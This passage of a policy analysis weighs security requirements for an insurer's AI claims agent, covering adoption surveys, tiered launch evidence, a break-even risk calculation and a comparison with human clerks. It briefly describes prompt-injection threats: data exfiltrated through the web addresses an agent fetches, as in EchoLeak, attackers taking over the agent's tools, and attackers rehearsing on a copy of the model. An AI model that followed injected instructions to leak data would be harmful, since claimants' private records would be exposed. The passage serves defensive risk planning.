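NIST also planned workshops for April 2026 on barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education. In *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, it asked applicants for a page on the barriers in their own organisation and sought concrete examples of projects that had succeeded or failed. Such examples could show whether a requirement had stopped a project, but NIST does not appear to have published any findings.

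A company can name a concern and still deploy an agent, so official statistics on companies that considered AI but do not use it come closer to showing what stops them. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that 53.61 per cent of such companies in the EU cited unclear legal consequences in 2025 and 52.72 per cent cited data protection, but more, 70.31 per cent, cited a lack of expertise. Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) reports similar figures for Germany in 2024, with 58 per cent citing legal consequences and 53 per cent data protection.

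Euronews (2026) reports the EU survey answers as shares of all businesses, which lowers the figures to 7.51 per cent for legal consequences and 7.95 per cent for data protection. Both sets of figures can be right, because only about one business in seven had considered AI and not adopted it. Companies could give several reasons, so the figures do not show which reason was decisive. The figures also cover AI in general, and the EU survey leaves out banks and insurers.

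There is better evidence that requirements change what companies deploy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43 per cent of businesses in a survey by the accounting firm KPMG had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not act alone. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* made their agents read-only, and one team that handled medical records had a contract forbidding its model supplier from training on those records.

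Other limits have little to do with security. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* notes that 68 per cent of the agents in the same study ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and attributes this mainly to the models' unreliability. The teams said they put quality ahead of security.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports interviews about software development at 12 companies. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, seven companies had reached level 1 in production, four level 2 and one level 3. Capable agents were available at every level, but a company's progress depended on whether it could limit the information an agent saw and what happened to its output. The sample is small, but the finding fits the larger studies. Requirements seem to narrow what agents do more often than they prevent deployment altogether.

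About 20 per cent of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs had actually constrained their company's use of AI. Asking whether security requirements had done the same would be more informative than another ranking of worries.

Surveys by companies that sell security products need particular caution. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 62 to 72 per cent of organisations that felt confident about preventing unauthorised access had experienced an AI-related case. In McKinsey's survey, only about 8 per cent of organisations reported any AI-related incident. The two surveys may define an incident differently, but AvePoint sells software for controlling access to data and benefits from a high figure.

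### What to require for each type of task

Sure's framework asks for less evidence when an agent's mistakes have small consequences, and lets the evaluator restrict an agent as well as approve or reject it. For leaks, the consequences depend mainly on who can receive what the agent produces. The insurer could therefore set its requirements as follows:

| Type of task | Example | Evidence needed before launch | Who accepts the residual risk |
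|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and read-only | Summarising claim files for adjusters | A test showing that the agent cannot open outside connections, except to a model supplier whose contract covers the data; a check that everyone who sees a summary may read its sources | Head of claims |
| Fixed recipients | Sending repair approvals to listed garages | Gateway tests with wrong recipients and wrong attachments; controls on who can change the list; a fixed message format; a complete log | Head of claims, once the head of security has confirmed the tests |
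| Open communication with outsiders | Answering strangers' emails in free text | All the evidence for fixed recipients except the message format; an enforced reader rule; a residual-risk statement; attack tests by people who know the design; a rehearsed shutdown and breach notice | Head of claims for ordinary leaks; the board for a bulk leak |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a read-only agent can work with almost no supervision, even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter any records. This is a good argument about wrong actions but a weaker one about leaks, because a read-only agent that can fetch web pages can still send data out in the addresses it requests, as in the EchoLeak attack. The insurer should check the agent's outside connections before relaxing supervision.

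Even if nobody can tamper with the list of fixed recipients, the agent could still tell a garage on it about a driver's injuries, so the message also needs a fixed format.

For open communication, the insurer should consider the worst case. David C says prompt injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The insurer can therefore go through the list of tools and ask what a stranger would do with each one. A tool that exports whole tables immediately fails this test.

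Whoever accepts the risk should be able to absorb the loss and to stop the agent. The head of claims can do both for a misdirected letter, but the decision to risk a €6 million loss should go to the board, which DORA makes ultimately responsible for the insurer's technology risk. The data protection officer should advise on the decision but not make it, because the GDPR does not allow that officer to have duties that create a conflict of interest.

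*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it as the agent proves reliable. Nobody can take back a letter once the recipient has read it, so any human check has to come before it is sent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 52.3 per cent of those surveyed checked the agent's work after it had finished. Checking then may be early enough for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late for a letter that the agent has already sent. A quarter also said they paid limited or declining attention to permissions, which adds to the problem of asking clerks for too many approvals.

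A good record can justify dropping the check for routine letters. It is weaker evidence that the agent can resist attacks, since a year without a successful attack may only mean that no skilled attacker tried.

### Calculating whether the agent pays for itself

Suppose the claims agent saves the insurer €3 million a year. The insurer has run only 10,000 tests and found no leaks, so it cannot rule out 300 small leaks a year. At €5,000 each, these would cost €1.5 million. There is also a probability p of a bulk leak in any one year, which would cost the €6 million worked out for 50,000 records. (All these figures are invented.) In millions of euros, the expected yearly gain is

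3 − 1.5 − 6p

The gain is zero when p = 0.25. The insurer can expect to make money if the chance of a bulk leak is below 25 per cent a year, and to lose money if it is above that.

The insurer has no good estimate of p. It would expect to gain about €1 million a year if it used the 8 per cent from McKinsey's survey, but to lose €2.2 million if it used AvePoint's 62 per cent. Neither survey measured bulk leaks from agents like this one.

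The insurer would take too long to estimate p from its own experience. If p were 25 per cent, the chance of ten years without a bulk leak would be 5.6 per cent, so the insurer would need 11 years without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 25 per cent. The agent and its attackers would have changed many times by then.

Attack tests do not settle the question either, because p also depends on the number of attacks. If 1,000 attack emails arrive in a year and each has the same independent chance of success, p reaches 25 per cent when about one in 3,500 attacks succeeds. With 10,000 emails, p reaches 25 per cent when about one in 35,000 succeeds. The insurer does not know how many emails to expect, and the number could jump once somebody publishes a method that works.

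Testing more ordinary letters improves only the estimate for small leaks. If 300,000 tests reduced the limit on small leaks from 300 a year to 11, the estimated cost of those leaks would fall to €55,000 and the break-even point would rise to 49 per cent. The agent would then look like a better investment, although the insurer would know no more about p.

Reducing the size of the possible loss is more useful. Suppose the insurer removes the export tool and has software limit the agent to one claim per email. An attacker would then need a separate successful email for every file. If staff noticed and stopped the agent after 500 files, the loss at €120 a record would be €60,000. The insurer could suffer 25 such attacks a year before it lost money, even if it still assumed 300 small leaks. In practice, a small breach costs more per record than a large one, because lawyers and investigators charge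 for their time whatever the number of files. Even so, the decision would depend less on a probability that nobody knows.

### Harms that savings should not offset

The calculation uses the insurer's costs, which can be much lower than the harm to claimants. One of the 300 small leaks might reveal the new address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband. Averaging the leaks at €5,000 each obscures how much worse that one is than the hundreds of harmless ones. The insurer keeps the savings even though the leak puts her in danger, and compensation could not undo an attack on her.

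The insurer also cannot make a forbidden disclosure lawful by paying compensation, even if the agent saves more than the compensation costs.

The insurer already accepts this danger when it lets clerks open her file, and any useful work with addresses carries some risk. It therefore cannot avoid every trade between usefulness and safety, but it can avoid this one with little work. Suppose 2,000 of its million emails a year concern people with a protected address, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each (invented figures). Keeping all of these claims away from the agent would take about 330 hours of work a year. When so little work removes a grave danger, the insurer should do that work without first estimating the probability of a leak.

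### Does an agent only have to leak less than employees?

Supporters of the claims agent could argue that it should replace clerks as soon as it leaks less data than they do. Waiting longer would expose more claimants' data, as would holding only agents strictly liable. It would also be odd to require perfection only from software, since security law does not require it of clerks.

The argument depends on comparable figures, which the insurer probably does not have. It usually learns about a clerk's mistake when somebody complains, but it searches the agent's letters for leaks automatically. To compare clerks and the agent fairly, it would have to give both a similar mix of claims and run the same check on their letters.

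Even with fair figures, an average doesn't show how quickly mistakes accumulate. The agent answers about 114 emails an hour, day and night. If a faulty update goes live at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 10 a.m. on Monday, it will affect about 7,300 replies. A clerk who misunderstands a new rule might send 50 letters (an invented figure) before a colleague notices. Limits on the agent's speed and automatic shutdowns reduce this difference, but only if the insurer has installed and tested them.

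An average also hides the difference between many separate mistakes and one that every copy of the agent makes. Suppose, using invented figures, that clerks cause about 100 unrelated leaks a year, while the agent causes none in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the remaining year. Both average about 100 leaks a year, but the agent's bad year could overwhelm the staff who notify claimants and could bankrupt a small company. The insurer should therefore compare the worst plausible years as well as the averages.

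The agent is also easier to attack, because an attacker who rents the same model can try thousands of messages in private and send the insurer only the best one. Criminals deceive clerks too, sometimes with just a confident telephone call, but they cannot practise on an exact copy of a particular clerk. To compare how easily the agent and its clerks can be deceived, the insurer would have to let the same testers attack both, with proper safeguards for the clerks.

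Finally, a clerk who leaks data can lose their job or face prosecution, and an agent cannot. If fear of dismissal makes clerks careful, their measured leak rate already reflects it, so this difference matters less when comparing the two. Clerks may also sell data or look up a neighbour out of curiosity, which the agent has no personal reason to do. The lack of a sanction is a better reason for making a named manager accountable for the agent than for rejecting the agent.

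A reasonable minimum for ordinary mistakes is that an agent leaks less than employees do. This is not enough if the agent can cause a bulk leak or if strangers can write to it, because employees do not fail in the same way.

### Do strict requirements help adoption or drive it underground?

Some of those who advised NIST think security requirements make companies more willing to use agents. *Agent Security RFI*, the submission from the think tank CNAS, warns that without mature frameworks, companies will either be too cautious to adopt agents or adopt them unchecked until there is a serious breach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which summarises other submissions, says Amazon's treats constraints as infrastructure that enables the use of agents. Amazon sells such infrastructure, so it would gain if companies accepted this view.

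The survey evidence for this view is weak. McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to report material benefits from AI. But organisations that can spend that much are usually large, and large companies are ahead with agents anyway. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 92 respondents with the best financial results from AI were also more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. But these respondents were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions, so they may simply have had more to control. The interviews in *Agentic AI in Industry* support the view better, because limits on access and output made production use possible.

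Others fear that strict rules will push staff towards unapproved tools. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) cites a survey by Gravitee in which only 14.4 per cent of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. It adds that many organisations do not know how many agents they have. Gravitee has a commercial interest in the survey's results because it sells software for managing agents. Agents without full approval may also have passed a partial review. Nor does the figure show that strict rules cause the lack of approvals, since companies with lax rules would have few full approvals too.

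The employee in NordLayer's account, though, got round a blocked connection with a new access token, which shows how it could happen. If the insurer banned AI altogether and clerks pasted 5 per cent (an invented share) of claims emails and files into their own chatbot accounts, 50,000 disclosures a year would go to suppliers with no contract and no log. Each would be a leak, although most would probably do less harm than a letter to a stranger.

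Which effect is larger probably depends on who has to do the extra work. Engineers only have to set up a gateway or a label on the fraud notes once, and it adds almost no work for clerks, but a form for every question gives clerks a reason to use private accounts instead. When the insurer bans those accounts, it can reduce that temptation by offering, on the same day, an approved internal agent that summarises files and drafts replies, and by asking clerks what they still use private accounts for.
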